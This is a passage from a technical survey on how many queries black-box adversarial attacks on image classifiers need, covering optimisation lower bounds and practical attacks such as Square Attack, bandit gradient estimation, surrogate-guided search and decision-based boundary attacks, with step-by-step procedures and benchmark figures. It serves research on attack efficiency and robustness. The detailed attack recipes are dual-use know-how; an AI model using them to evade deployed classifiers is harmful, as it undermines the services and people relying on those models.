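A deployed classifier usually returns the same scores whenever it receives the same input, so the attacker faces no random noise. This makes lower bounds harder to prove, because one exact number can contain any amount of information. Suppose an attacker knows that a loss is linear, that it is zero at the original input and that its three slopes are whole numbers from 0 to 9. If they change the three input values by 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and the loss becomes 4.72, the slopes must be 4, 7 and 2, so one query has revealed the whole gradient.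 This would not work on any real model with 3,072 input values, but a proof about exact values has to rule out every such trick.

Kerger (2026), in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, did so for deterministic algorithms, which make no random choices. For convex functions with a limited slope and a tolerance of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, an algorithm needs on the order of $d$ queries with gradients, but at least on the order of $d^2/\log d$ with exact function values alone. Protasov's 1996 algorithm comes within logarithmic factors of this lower bound. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol Pro found the proof, and Kerger published a version checked in the proof language Lean.

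The proof uses an adversary who answers the algorithm's queries before choosing a function. The adversary keeps a set of candidate functions and gives answers that eliminate few of them. If the algorithm makes too few queries, two candidates remain whose minima are far apart, and its output must be wrong for at least one. The adversary can then choose that candidate as the function, since a deterministic algorithm would have made the same queries had it been the function from the start.

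This argument fails against an algorithm that chooses its queries at random, because the adversary would have to fix the function before the random choices. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, therefore drew the function itself at random. If every deterministic algorithm does badly on average over such functions, so does every randomised one, since it amounts to a random choice among deterministic algorithms. For small enough $\tau$ and large enough $d$, they proved that

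$$N \ge c\, \frac{d \, \min\{d,\, 1/\tau^2\}}{\log \min\{d,\, 1/\tau^2\}} ,$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on neither $d$ nor $\tau$. When $\tau$ is above $1/\sqrt{d}$, this is $d/\tau^2$ up to a logarithm, just as with noisy pairs. Removing the noise therefore doesn't remove the factor of $d$.

Each random function in this proof is the maximum of several linear functions with hidden slope vectors. A good solution must point substantially against the sum of these vectors. Each query returns the function's value at one point, and Zhang and colleagues showed that this changes the best available guess of the sum only slightly, so the algorithm needs many queries before its guess is good enough.

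Smoothness reduces the number of steps but leaves the factor of $d$ in place. *Near-Optimal Deterministic Exact-Value Complexity for Smooth Convex Optimization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, on convex functions whose gradient changes at a limited rate, deterministic algorithms need on the order of $d/\sqrt{\tau}$ exact values for moderate tolerances $\tau$, against $1/\sqrt{\tau}$ gradients. Up to a constant, the best method in this range is to use $d + 1$ queries at each step to estimate the gradient by finite differences, then pass the estimate to an accelerated gradient method. *Near-Optimal Exact-Value Zeroth-Order Complexity for Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization* (2026) proves a corresponding bound of about $d\sqrt{\kappa}$ at high accuracy, where $\kappa$ is the condition number.

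### Non-convex functions

Neural network losses are not convex, so theorists usually look for a point where the gradient norm is at most $\tau$ rather than for the global optimum. With exact gradients, finding such a point takes about $1/\tau^2$ steps on smooth functions.

Xia and Yuan (2026), in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*, asked whether the number of queries an algorithm needs without gradients must scale with the product of the dimension $d$ and the accuracy term $1/\tau^2$. Separate lower bounds of $d$ and $1/\tau^2$ prove only that it needs at least the larger of the two. For $d = 3{,}072$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the larger is 3,072 queries, whereas the product is 307,200. An algorithm might conceivably learn the useful directions once, using about $d$ queries, and then reuse them at every step.

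They proved that the costs do multiply. Every algorithm, randomised or not, needs on the order of $d/\tau^2$ exact values or $d/\tau^4$ noisy ones, provided $d$ is large enough relative to $1/\tau^2$. Their hard function has about $1/\tau^2$ stages, each with a new hidden direction. Queries reveal almost nothing about the next direction until the algorithm has located the current one, which takes about $d$ exact values. Finding earlier directions doesn't reduce the number of values needed for later ones, and the gradient becomes small only after the last stage, so the algorithm has to go through all of them.

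Known methods reach the bound when function values are exact. *On Complexity of Model-Based Derivative-Free Methods* (Chaudhry and Scheinberg, 2025) analyses trust-region methods, which fit a simple model to sampled values and minimise it within a small region. If the sample points are as far apart as the region is wide, the guarantee is of order $d^2/\tau^2$. Shrinking the spacing by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ improves it to $d/\tau^2$. Closer spacing also makes the method more sensitive to errors in the function values, so when these are inexact the guarantee holds only for larger tolerances.

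| Functions and answers | With gradients | With values only | Lower bound for values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, noisy pairs | $1/\tau^2$ | $d/\tau^2$ | Duchi and colleagues |
| Convex, exact, $\tau \ge 1/\sqrt{d}$ | $1/\tau^2$ | $d/\tau^2$ | Zhang and colleagues |
| Smooth convex, exact, deterministic | $1/\sqrt{\tau}$ | $d/\sqrt{\tau}$ | Wu and colleagues |
| Smooth non-convex, noisy | $1/\tau^4$ | $d/\tau^4$ | Xia and Yuan |
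| Smooth non-convex, exact | $1/\tau^2$ | $d/\tau^2$ | Xia and Yuan |

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. In the convex rows, $\tau$ is a gap in the function's value, and in the other two rows it is the length of the gradient.

### Low effective dimension

The bounds for smooth functions allow the function to curve strongly in many directions. If most directions are nearly flat, a smaller number may replace $d$ in these bounds. Peng, Tang and Jia (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, worked out when this happens.

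Let $\beta$ be the largest curvature in any direction. The sum of the upward curvatures over all $d$ directions could then be as large as $\beta d$. Peng, Tang and Jia assume that this sum is at most $\beta E$ wherever the function is below its starting value, and that one fixed matrix bounds the curvature throughout that region. $E$ acts as an effective dimension. It is at most $k$ if the function depends on only $k$ directions, but it can also be small if the function curves slightly in every direction.

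Let $\Delta$ be the furthest the function can fall from its starting value, and let $K = \beta\Delta/\tau^2$, which is roughly the number of gradient steps needed. When $EK \le d$, the numbers of exact values needed are about

$$N_{\text{random}} \approx EK \qquad \text{and} \qquad N_{\text{deterministic}} \approx d \, \min\{K, \sqrt{EK}\} ,$$

up to constants and, for deterministic algorithms, a small logarithmic factor. With $d = 150{,}528$, $E = 10$ and $K = 100$, these are 1,000 and 4.8 million. Including its constants, the guarantee for the randomised method is 14,603 queries.

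That method measures the slope along one random direction, takes a step and keeps it only if the function falls. It can take long steps because a random direction lies mostly along flat directions. A deterministic algorithm has to find the curved directions, and an adversary can hide each of them until the algorithm has made about $d$ queries. In a test on synthetic functions with $d = 100{,}000$, a two-query random method reached its target after 38 queries, while coordinate-by-coordinate finite differences needed 600,001.

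A program that draws its random directions from a fixed seed is also deterministic. Peng and colleagues built functions that curved only in a direction perpendicular to every query of one such run, and that run never reached its target. With fresh seeds, 17 to 20 of 20 runs succeeded. The failure matters less to an attacker because classifiers aren't trained to defeat one particular seed.

It is unclear how much an attacker would gain from a low effective dimension. Peng and colleagues put the local value of $E$ below 15,000 during fine-tuning of a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights. That value describes curvature with respect to the weights, whereas an attack changes the input.

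In an attack, the part of a random step perpendicular to the gradient also uses up the perturbation budget, whereas in flat, unbounded space it does no harm. A low $E$ doesn't prevent this, since it happens even on a linear loss, which has no curvature.

### Queries against a trained classifier

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, proved a lower bound on the query complexity of attacks themselves. Their attacker queries a binary classifier and sees only the labels it returns. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm and the data distribution, but not the training examples. After the queries, the attacker must commit to a rule that assigns a perturbation to every possible input. The query complexity is the number of queries needed to cause at least half as many errors as the best white-box attack, with 99% probability over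 the choice of training examples.

Their bound follows from counting. With $q$ yes-or-no answers, there are at most $2^q$ possible sets of answers, so the attacker can end up with at most $2^q$ different rules. Suppose no single rule succeeds against more than a share $s$ of the classifiers that training could have produced. All the rules together then cover at most $2^q s$, and a 99% success rate requires

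$$q \ge \log_2 \frac{0.99}{s} .$$

If the best rule works against only one classifier in $2^{100}$, the attacker needs about 100 queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe this as a bound in terms of the entropy of the decision boundary, because $s$ is small when the boundary could lie in many places.

The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on the learning algorithm. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so queries in one region reveal almost nothing about the boundary elsewhere. On a simple task with two parallel lines of points, an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples to come close to the white-box error. If a linear classifier separates the same points, the attacker can use two binary searches to find two points on its boundary, which determine the whole line.

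Głuch and Urbanke argue that attacking a network with quadratic activations, trained to separate two concentric spheres, takes at least on the order of $d$ queries. They prove this only for a simplified version of the network's errors, and conjecture that the real network is no easier to attack. The real network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid with about $d^2$ parameters, so they expect roughly $d^2$ queries to be enough.

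They also prove that, under certain conditions, a more accurate classifier needs more queries to attack, but the guaranteed number is small at ordinary error rates. Even with the most favourable constant, a model that misclassifies 0.1% of normal inputs and is vulnerable on half of them is guaranteed to withstand only seven queries. These bounds are also on the total queries for an attack, after which the attacker can perturb any number of inputs, so they aren't comparable with query counts per image. The counting argument doesn't cover score-based attacks.

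### Why the bounds need not bind a real attack

A lower bound for a class of functions concerns the hardest function in the class, which the proof often constructs to hide information from the algorithm. An attacker faces one classifier, trained to recognise photographs, which may be far easier to optimise against than the worst case.

The attacker can also stop just across the decision boundary, where the gradient may be large. The model may still correctly classify a point where the gradient is tiny. The bounds of Xia and Yuan and of Peng and colleagues therefore apply to a different task from the attacker's.

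Whether the convex bounds apply to an attack depends on how close to the optimum the attacker has to get. If the slope is at most $G$ and the perturbation has length at most $R$, the loss can change by at most $GR$. In the Euclidean case, the inequality of Duchi and colleagues restricts only algorithms that must end within $GR/24$ of the optimum, or about 4% of that maximum. It does not apply to an attacker who needs only a fifth of the possible gain. Kerger's proof guarantees its bound at a tolerance of $10^{-7}/\sqrt{d}$, far finer than any attack requires.

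Still, the factor of $d$ remains even at coarse tolerances. If the loss is linear and its gradient is equally likely to point in any direction, then once the attacker knows the loss at the original input, each further exact value gives the slope along one direction and nothing about directions perpendicular to those already tried. No algorithm can therefore do better on average than the perturbation from the cosine calculation, which achieves about $\sqrt{q/d}$ of the possible $L_2$ gain after $q$ queries. Achieving a fifth of the gain takes about 120 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 6,000 on an ImageNet image.

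This calculation assumes the attacker knows nothing about the gradient's direction. Gradients of trained classifiers are not uniformly random, and these figures do not apply to an attacker who can partly predict the gradient before the first query.

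## How do practical query attacks succeed with so few queries?

An attacker who knows nothing about the gradient's direction needs about 6,000 queries to get a fifth of the gain from an $L_2$ step along the gradient, on an image with 150,528 values. Published attacks often need far fewer. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) fooled the ImageNet network ResNet-50 on almost every image tried, using 73 queries on average and an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05. An attacker with no knowledge of the gradient would get only about 2% of the gain from a gradient-sign step with 73 queries.

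Two explanations are both partly right. The images may lie so close to a decision boundary that 2% is enough. The attacker may also have a prior, an assumption about which directions are likely to work, that supplies some of the information the gradient would have provided.

### Many images lie close to a boundary

Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran a version of their attack that made almost no assumptions about images. It started from random noise, changed scattered pixels and gave each changed value a random sign. It still fooled ResNet-50 on almost every image, with an average of 393 queries and a median of 132.

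After 393 queries, an attacker without a prior can expect at most about 5% of the gradient-sign gain. If the loss were linear, an image misclassified at this point would also be misclassified after a gradient step with one-twentieth of the budget, which is less than one grey level out of 255. Many of the images must therefore have been very close to a decision boundary relative to the budget.

Query attacks depend on this closeness much more than gradient attacks do. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) attacked the ImageNet network Inception v3 with three budgets and at most 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the success rate, followed by the average number of queries in successful attacks.

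| Attack | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | $\varepsilon = 0.03$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 gradient steps | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Moon and colleagues | 98.5%, 722 | 95.9%, 1,129 | 81.3%, 2,141 |
| NES | 80.3%, 1,660 | 74.8%, 2,049 | 48.2%, 3,598 |

The number of queries also depends on the task. With the largest budget and a randomly chosen target label, the attack by Moon and colleagues took 7,485 queries on average, about ten times as many as the untargeted version.

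### Low resolution and low frequencies

The most common prior is that neighbouring pixels have similar gradient entries. The attacker divides the image into square tiles and, within each colour channel, changes all the pixels in a tile by the same amount. A grid of 50 by 50 tiles with three colour channels has 7,500 values, 20 times fewer than the 150,528 in the full image.

Having fewer values does not save queries by itself. Let $m$ be the number of tile values, and let $A$ be the cosine between the gradient and its tiled version, in which the average over each tile replaces the individual entries. An attacker who measures slopes along $q$ perpendicular tiled directions gets an estimate with a typical cosine of

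$$A \sqrt{q/m} \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \sqrt{q/d} .$$

If the gradient pointed in a random direction, $A^2$ would average $m/d$ and the two expressions would be about equal. Tiling helps only if the gradient aligns with the tiled directions more than it would by chance, which for the 50 by 50 grid means $A$ above 0.22. The number of queries needed for a given cosine then falls by a factor of $A^2 d/m$. Tiling also limits the cosine the attacker can reach to at most $A$.

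Ilyas and colleagues measured $A$ on 5,000 ImageNet images and found that it stayed relatively high even with large tiles. Other attackers use the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves, and keep only the waves that vary slowly across the image. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), a score-based attack that aims to change a classifier's top $K$ predictions, keeps the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction, which leaves 9,408 of the 150,528 components.

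*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) indicates how good these low-frequency directions are. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack still succeeded on every image when restricted to the lowest 1/64 of the frequency components. The mean squared perturbation was about three times larger than without the restriction, so the perturbation was about 1.7 times longer. For a random subspace of the same size, the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule of Fawzi and colleagues predicts a perturbation eight times longer. Success rates did eventually fall as the subspace shrank.

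*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) compares equal numbers of low, middle, high and randomly chosen frequency components. The low frequencies always gave the highest success rate, which confirms that the benefit comes from the choice of directions and not just from the smaller search space.

The measured query savings are smaller. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, restricted a gradient-estimating $L_2$ attack to the 7,500-value grid and saved 30% to 50% of the queries on three ImageNet networks. By the formula above, halving the queries corresponds to an $A$ of only about 0.3. The low-frequency experiment suggests a much better fit, possibly because a white-box attack with many steps can find a smooth perturbation even where the gradient at each point is mostly fine-grained.

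Tiling also makes random noise more dangerous. If the gradient entries within each tile are equal, using one random sign per tile instead of one per pixel multiplies the typical gain by the tile's side length in pixels. For 50 tiles across a 224-pixel image, the factor is 4.5. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* reports that a single random tiled pattern with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ often fools ImageNet networks. The same number of tiles was the most damaging for all three architectures tested, regardless of the size of the noise.

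### Searching only the corners

For a linear loss, the best $L_\infty$ step changes every value by the full $\varepsilon$ and so ends at a corner of the allowed region. Real losses are not linear, but when Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most perturbation values also ended at the limits.

An attacker can therefore ignore the interior and decide only between plus and minus for each value. Moon and colleagues write this as a choice of a set $S$ of values to raise, with all the others lowered:

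$$F(S) = L\Big( x + \varepsilon \sum_{i \in S} e_i - \varepsilon \sum_{i \notin S} e_i \Big) .$$

There are $2^d$ possible sets, so the attacker can't try them all. Moon and colleagues search greedily, starting with large blocks of pixels:

1. Divide each colour channel into an 8 by 8 grid, which gives 192 blocks. Set every block to $-\varepsilon$.
2. Measure how much the loss would rise if each block switched to $+\varepsilon$, and rank the blocks by this gain. To make progress sooner, work through the blocks in batches of 64.
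3. Measure the top block again, since earlier switches may have changed its gain. If it still ranks first and the gain is positive, switch it. If another block now ranks higher, put it back in the ranking with its new gain.
4. When no switch helps, check in the same way whether any block should return to $-\varepsilon$.
5. Split every block into four and repeat.

Most attacks succeed before reaching the smallest blocks. Step 3 saves many queries because it doesn't measure every block again after each switch. It is guaranteed to pick the best block only if gains shrink as more blocks switch, a property called submodularity. Moon and colleagues show that submodularity can fail even for a logistic loss with two inputs, where the first switch raises the loss by 0.57 and the second by 1.43. Even so, a corner search of this kind reached slightly higher losses than white-box PGD on 100 CIFAR-10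 images.

On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the full attack fooled 48.0% of images with 1,261 queries on average, while NES fooled 29.5% with 2,872. These averages understate the difference, because fooling harder images raises an attack's average. On the images that NES could fool, the corner search needed only 247 queries.

Searching only corners can also lower an attack's success rate. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* compares two versions of an evolution strategy that learns a separate step size for each value. In untargeted attacks with 30 tiles, the version that sampled only corners needed a median of 20 queries, compared with 189 for the continuous version. In targeted attacks with 50 tiles, however, the corner version succeeded on 64.2% of images and the continuous version on 94.0%. The restriction to corners can't fully explain the lower success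 rate, since Moon and colleagues also searched only corners and succeeded on 99.9% of their targets.

### Square Attack

Square Attack combines corners with a spatial prior and a very simple search. Like the (1+1) evolution strategy, it tests one candidate per query and keeps it only if the loss improves, a rule that Javeri and colleagues still describe as common in 2026. The $L_\infty$ version works as follows:

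1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. At first it covers 5% of the image, which is 50 by 50 pixels on a 224-pixel image.
3. For each colour channel, choose a random sign and set the perturbation throughout the square to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$.
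4. Query the model. If the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival has fallen, keep the square. Otherwise, restore the previous values.
5. Repeat until the label changes, halving the area of the square at fixed points. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the first halving comes after 10 queries, and the last leaves squares of 3 by 3 pixels.

The average attack uses 73 queries and makes at most 73 yes-or-no comparisons, so the attacker learns at most 73 bits about the model. The gradient's signs alone amount to 150,528 bits. The attack can work with so little feedback only because its random proposals are unusually likely to be good.

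Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 by changing the proposals. Every version in the table started from stripes, used corner values and changed the same number of pixels at each stage.

| Pixels changed | Signs | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per colour channel | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | 153 | 15 |
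| Rectangle | One per colour channel | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour channel | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels and giving them a common sign reduced the average number of queries by a factor of 5.5. The stripes mattered less. Starting the final version from random noise instead raised its average only to 91, although its median rose from 11 to 26. On this network, assumptions about the structure of images saved about four-fifths of the queries, but they don't explain why the weakest version needed only about 400.

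Square perturbations suit attacks on convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small filters across the image. A filter's output can change most when every pixel under it has changed. A 3 by 3 filter fits entirely inside a 10 by 10 square at 64 positions, inside a 5 by 20 rectangle of the same area at 54, and inside a 2 by 50 strip at none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given area, shapes as close as possible to a square contain the most filter positions.

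This argument concerns the largest possible change, and a particular filter may produce a much smaller one. An edge-detecting filter, for example, may barely respond to the inside of a uniform square because its positive and negative weights cancel. The comparison of shapes in the table is therefore better evidence. It also shows that low frequencies are not the only useful structure, since the stripes alternate rapidly across the image. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes because they found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to them.

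The next table compares Square Attack with earlier attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. Each cell gives the average and median number of queries, then the failure rate. All the attacks used $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and at most 10,000 queries, and the query counts cover only successful attacks. Bandits is the attack by Ilyas and colleagues described below.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
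| Bandits | 957, 218, 3.4% | 727, 136, 1.4% | 394, 36, 2.0% |
| SignHunter | 471, 95, 1.0% | 129, 39, 0.1% | 95, 43, 0.3% |
| Square Attack | 197, 24, 0.3% | 73, 11, 0.0% | 31, 1, 0.0% |

The median of one query on VGG-16 means that the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

The $L_2$ version of Square Attack erases the perturbation in one window and uses the freed budget in another, because all the pixels share an $L_2$ budget. With a budget of 5, it needed 616 queries on average on ResNet-50, and it failed on 7.1% of images on Inception v3. In their *SoK* survey, Suya and colleagues conclude that search-based attacks tend to do better under a fixed budget, especially in $L_\infty$, while gradient-estimating attacks tend to do better when the goal is the smallest perturbation.

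### Remembering the previous gradient

Attackers who estimate gradients can also use priors. Ilyas and colleagues first argued that such attackers could improve little further without priors. Measuring $q$ slopes gives $q$ equations for $d$ unknown gradient entries. The least-squares method chooses the shortest gradient that satisfies all the equations, and it has the smallest error if the attacker assumes no prior knowledge of the gradient.

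They then proved a bound on the difference between this estimate and the NES estimate when $q$ is far below $d$. The bound is loose, because it allows a difference much larger than the quantities it compares. But their conclusion agrees with the earlier calculation that random and perpendicular directions do almost equally well when there are few of them. A better estimator therefore needs information beyond what the current queries provide.

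Ilyas and colleagues used two sources. One was the similarity of neighbouring pixels. The other was the similarity between gradients at successive steps, which makes the last estimate a good first guess for the next. Their attack keeps a running guess $v$ of the gradient on a coarse grid:

1. Enlarge $v$ to the size of the image and take a short step along it.
2. Draw a random direction $u$ on the coarse grid. Query the model at two points near the current image, one displaced along $v$ tilted towards $u$ and the other along $v$ tilted away from $u$.
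3. Shift $v$ towards whichever tilt gave the higher loss, in proportion to the difference.
4. Repeat with the updated $v$.

Each round takes only two queries, but $v$ accumulates what the attacker has learned in all earlier rounds. The method comes from bandit optimisation, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the resulting loss.

The table separates the effects of the two priors in untargeted attacks on Inception v3. The query counts are averages over the images that NES attacked successfully, and the failure rates cover all images.

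| Attack | $L_\infty$ queries | $L_\infty$ failures | $L_2$ queries | $L_2$ failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| Bandits, previous gradient only | 1,214 | 11.6% | 2,421 | 30.4% |
| Bandits, both priors | 703 | 4.6% | 999 | 15.5% |

Remembering the gradient saved 30% of the queries under $L_\infty$ and 18% under $L_2$, and adding tiles saved a further 42% and 59%.

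Bandits lost this advantage on targeted attacks. When Moon and colleagues tuned both methods for random target labels on ImageNet, bandits needed 26,421 queries on average and NES 16,284. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) also found bandits less competitive on targeted attacks, with an 88% success rate compared with 100% for NES. The bandit method has several settings to tune, and values that suit an easy untargeted attack may not suit a long targeted one.

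### Borrowing a gradient from another model

An attacker can compute a surrogate model's gradients without querying the target, but attacks that rely on transfer alone often fail. In tests by Suya and colleagues, adversarial examples built on several surrogates at once made the target output the attacker's chosen wrong label for 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images but only 3.4% of ImageNet images.

Even when an adversarial example fails to transfer, the surrogate's gradient may be a useful prior. Let $\alpha$ be its cosine similarity with the target's gradient. An estimate from slopes along $q$ random directions typically has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{q/d}$, so the surrogate's gradient is about as accurate as an estimate from $\alpha^2 d$ queries. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, this is about 1,500 queries for an image with 150,528 values and 31 for a CIFAR-10 image.

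In a space with 150,528 dimensions, two directions can be almost perpendicular and still agree far more than chance would predict. This helps to reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Suya and colleagues found that surrogate and target gradients were almost perpendicular on MNIST and CIFAR-10, noted that earlier researchers had seen the same on ImageNet, and concluded that simply combining the gradients would not work. Cheng and colleagues saved many queries by combining them more carefully.

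Cheng and colleagues draw random directions that lean towards the normalised surrogate gradient $v$:

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\, v + \sqrt{1 - \lambda}\; r_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to $v$. The attacker measures the slope along each $u_i$ and averages as before. If $\lambda$ is 0, the surrogate has no influence, and if it is 1, the attacker simply follows the surrogate.

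The best $\lambda$ depends on $\alpha$, $q$ and $d$. For an Inception v3 image, which has 268,203 values, and 50 directions per step, their formula sets $\lambda$ to 1 when $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.019, because even such a weak surrogate is a better guide than 50 new slopes. The attacker estimates $\alpha$ by measuring the slope along $v$ and dividing it by the length of the target's gradient. Every ten steps, the attacker estimates that length from ten random slopes.

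Cheng and colleagues tested the method in untargeted $L_2$ attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The table gives the average number of queries in successful attacks. All success rates were above 97%.

| Directions | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| Random, on the 7,500-value grid | 910 | 372 | 429 |
| Leaning towards the surrogate | 745 | 331 | 265 |
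| Both priors | 649 | 250 | 232 |

The surrogate alone saved 43% of the queries on Inception v3 and 61% on ResNet-50, perhaps because ResNet-50 has a similar design to the surrogate. Adding the surrogate to the grid saved less than adding it to random directions, so the priors overlap.

A hybrid attack instead uses the surrogate to choose the starting point. The attacker builds an adversarial example on the surrogate and tries it on the target. If it fails, they start the query attack from that example rather than from the original image. Suya and colleagues tested this in targeted attacks, dividing the total number of queries by the number of adversarial examples found. On CIFAR-10, this average fell from 1,203 to 276 for AutoZOOM, a gradient-estimating attack. Part of the reduction came from examples that transferred immediately, but even without these the average fell from 2,143 to 781.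 On ImageNet, the average for NES fell only from 18,797 to 14,430.

Combining a strong search with a good starting point can greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs. In the *SoK* survey by Suya and colleagues, Square Attack needed 2,317 queries on average without surrogate models and 117 when it started from examples built on four surrogates. ODS-RGF, an existing attack that uses gradients from the same surrogates to choose its query directions, needed 1,242.

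### When a surrogate misleads

The prior-guided estimator works only if the attacker gives the surrogate a suitable weight. When Cheng and colleagues fixed the weight $\lambda$ at 0.5 and used the 7,500-value grid, the attack needed 1,047 queries on Inception v3, more than the 910 it needed with no surrogate. The surrogate's gradient also became less similar to the target's as the attack went on, so the best weight fell. An attacker who keeps the initial weight will rely too much on the surrogate.

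Surrogates can also be sensitive to different features from the target. Ordinary surrogates reduced the number of queries AutoZOOM needed by 77% against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but by only 4% against an adversarially trained one. With adversarially trained surrogates, the reductions were 36% against the ordinary network and 21% against the adversarially trained one. Suya and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely on more meaningful image features, so a perturbation that exploits an ordinary network's weaknesses may not work on them. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained can't be sure which kind of surrogate to use.

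A two-dimensional example in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* shows a simple way transfer can fail. The surrogate is a linear classifier and the target is a small neural network, both trained on the same kind of data. Following the surrogate's gradient moves a sample across the surrogate's straight boundary but often not across the target's. The transfer attack fooled the target in only 29 of 100 runs.

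Success on the surrogate is also a poor guide to when to stop. In the *SoK* experiments, transfer attacks reached 100% success on the local models almost immediately, well before their success against the target peaked. Running one method for longer raised its success in targeted attacks on an ordinary ImageNet network from under 20% to nearly 80%. Against an adversarially trained network, however, another method's success peaked after about ten iterations, although the local loss was still improving.

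Most of the savings above assume surrogates trained on the same data as the target, or very similar data. Owners of commercial models often keep their training data private, and Suya and colleagues cite evidence that transfer attacks are much less successful without this overlap. Query counts also leave out the work of training a surrogate, which Andriushchenko and colleagues point out is especially demanding for ImageNet. An attacker who can download a suitable model avoids that work, but one who must train a surrogate to attack a single image may find it less work to send the extra queries.

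## Does estimating a gradient still pay when only the predicted label is visible?

All the estimators described so far measure slopes from scores, which some services don't return. Write $\phi(x') = 1$ if the model gives the input $x'$ a wrong label and $\phi(x') = -1$ if it gives the right one. In a targeted attack, $\phi$ is 1 only for the target label. Around a correctly classified image, $\phi$ is $-1$ everywhere, so every finite difference there is zero. It jumps to 1 at the decision boundary and is flat again on the other side. Decision-based attackers therefore have to search a narrow region around the boundary, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) points out.

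To reach the decision boundary, the attacker starts from an input to which the model already gives a label the attacker wants, such as the original plus heavy noise or a real image of the target class. A binary search along the line between this input and the original finds a point on the boundary. Each query halves the search interval, so ten queries reduce it to about a thousandth of its initial length. The attacker then moves along the boundary towards the original.

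The starting point matters most in targeted attacks. In one set of targeted ImageNet attacks, *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) started from a single random image of the target class and reached a first boundary point at an $L_2$ distance of about 85 after about 20 queries. Trying 50 such images and keeping the best reduced the distance by more than 30 but took about 110 more queries.

### Boundary Attack

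Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published the first decision-based attack, Boundary Attack, in 2018. It is a random walk:

1. From the current misclassified point, take a random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original the same.
2. Take a small step towards the original.
3. Query the model. If the label is still wrong, keep the new point. Otherwise, go back.
4. Lengthen or shorten both steps according to how often recent candidates succeeded.

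This is much like the (1+1) evolution strategy, with the distance as the objective and the wrong label as a constraint, and it is slow for the same reason. On a CIFAR-10 image, a random sideways step of a tenth of the distance typically moves the point towards or away from a flat boundary by only 0.18% of that distance. Half of these steps go the wrong way, and the rest allow only a small step towards the original image.

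Better proposals help when only the label is visible, as they do when scores are available. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2019) recast the walk as biased sampling and tested biases towards certain image frequencies, certain regions of the image, and a surrogate's gradient. According to Reza and colleagues, the frequency bias, which uses a smooth random texture called Perlin noise, helped the most.

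### Why the boundary normal can replace the gradient

A boundary point $b$ has a margin $M$ of exactly zero. For a small step $z$, the linear approximation is therefore

$$M(b + z) \approx \nabla M \cdot z ,$$

with no constant term. The label is wrong when $M$ is negative, so a single label gives the sign of the slope along $z$. Elsewhere, the margin at the starting point is too large for a small step to change its sign.

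The gradient of $M$ is perpendicular to the boundary because $M$ is constant along the boundary. The unit normal $n$ that points into the misclassified region has the same direction as $-\nabla M$. An attacker can't determine the gradient's length from labels around $b$, but this doesn't matter if the attack needs only a direction.

To estimate $n$, the attacker queries the model at $q$ random points around $b$ and adds up the displacements, reversing those that left the label correct:

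$$\hat n \propto \sum_{i=1}^{q} \phi(b + z_i)\, z_i .$$

*Mind the Gap* (2025) gives essentially this formula for the attack HopSkipJump, and Reza and colleagues use it too. If the boundary is flat near $b$ and the $z_i$ are Gaussian, the squared cosine of the angle between $\hat n$ and $n$ is about

$$\frac{q}{q + (\pi/2)\, d} .$$

For small $q$ this is $0.64\,q/d$, compared with $q/d$ for exact slopes. So once the attacker is on the boundary, a label contributes almost two-thirds as much as an exact score. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes about 1,600 labels for a CIFAR-10 image and 79,000 for an ImageNet image.

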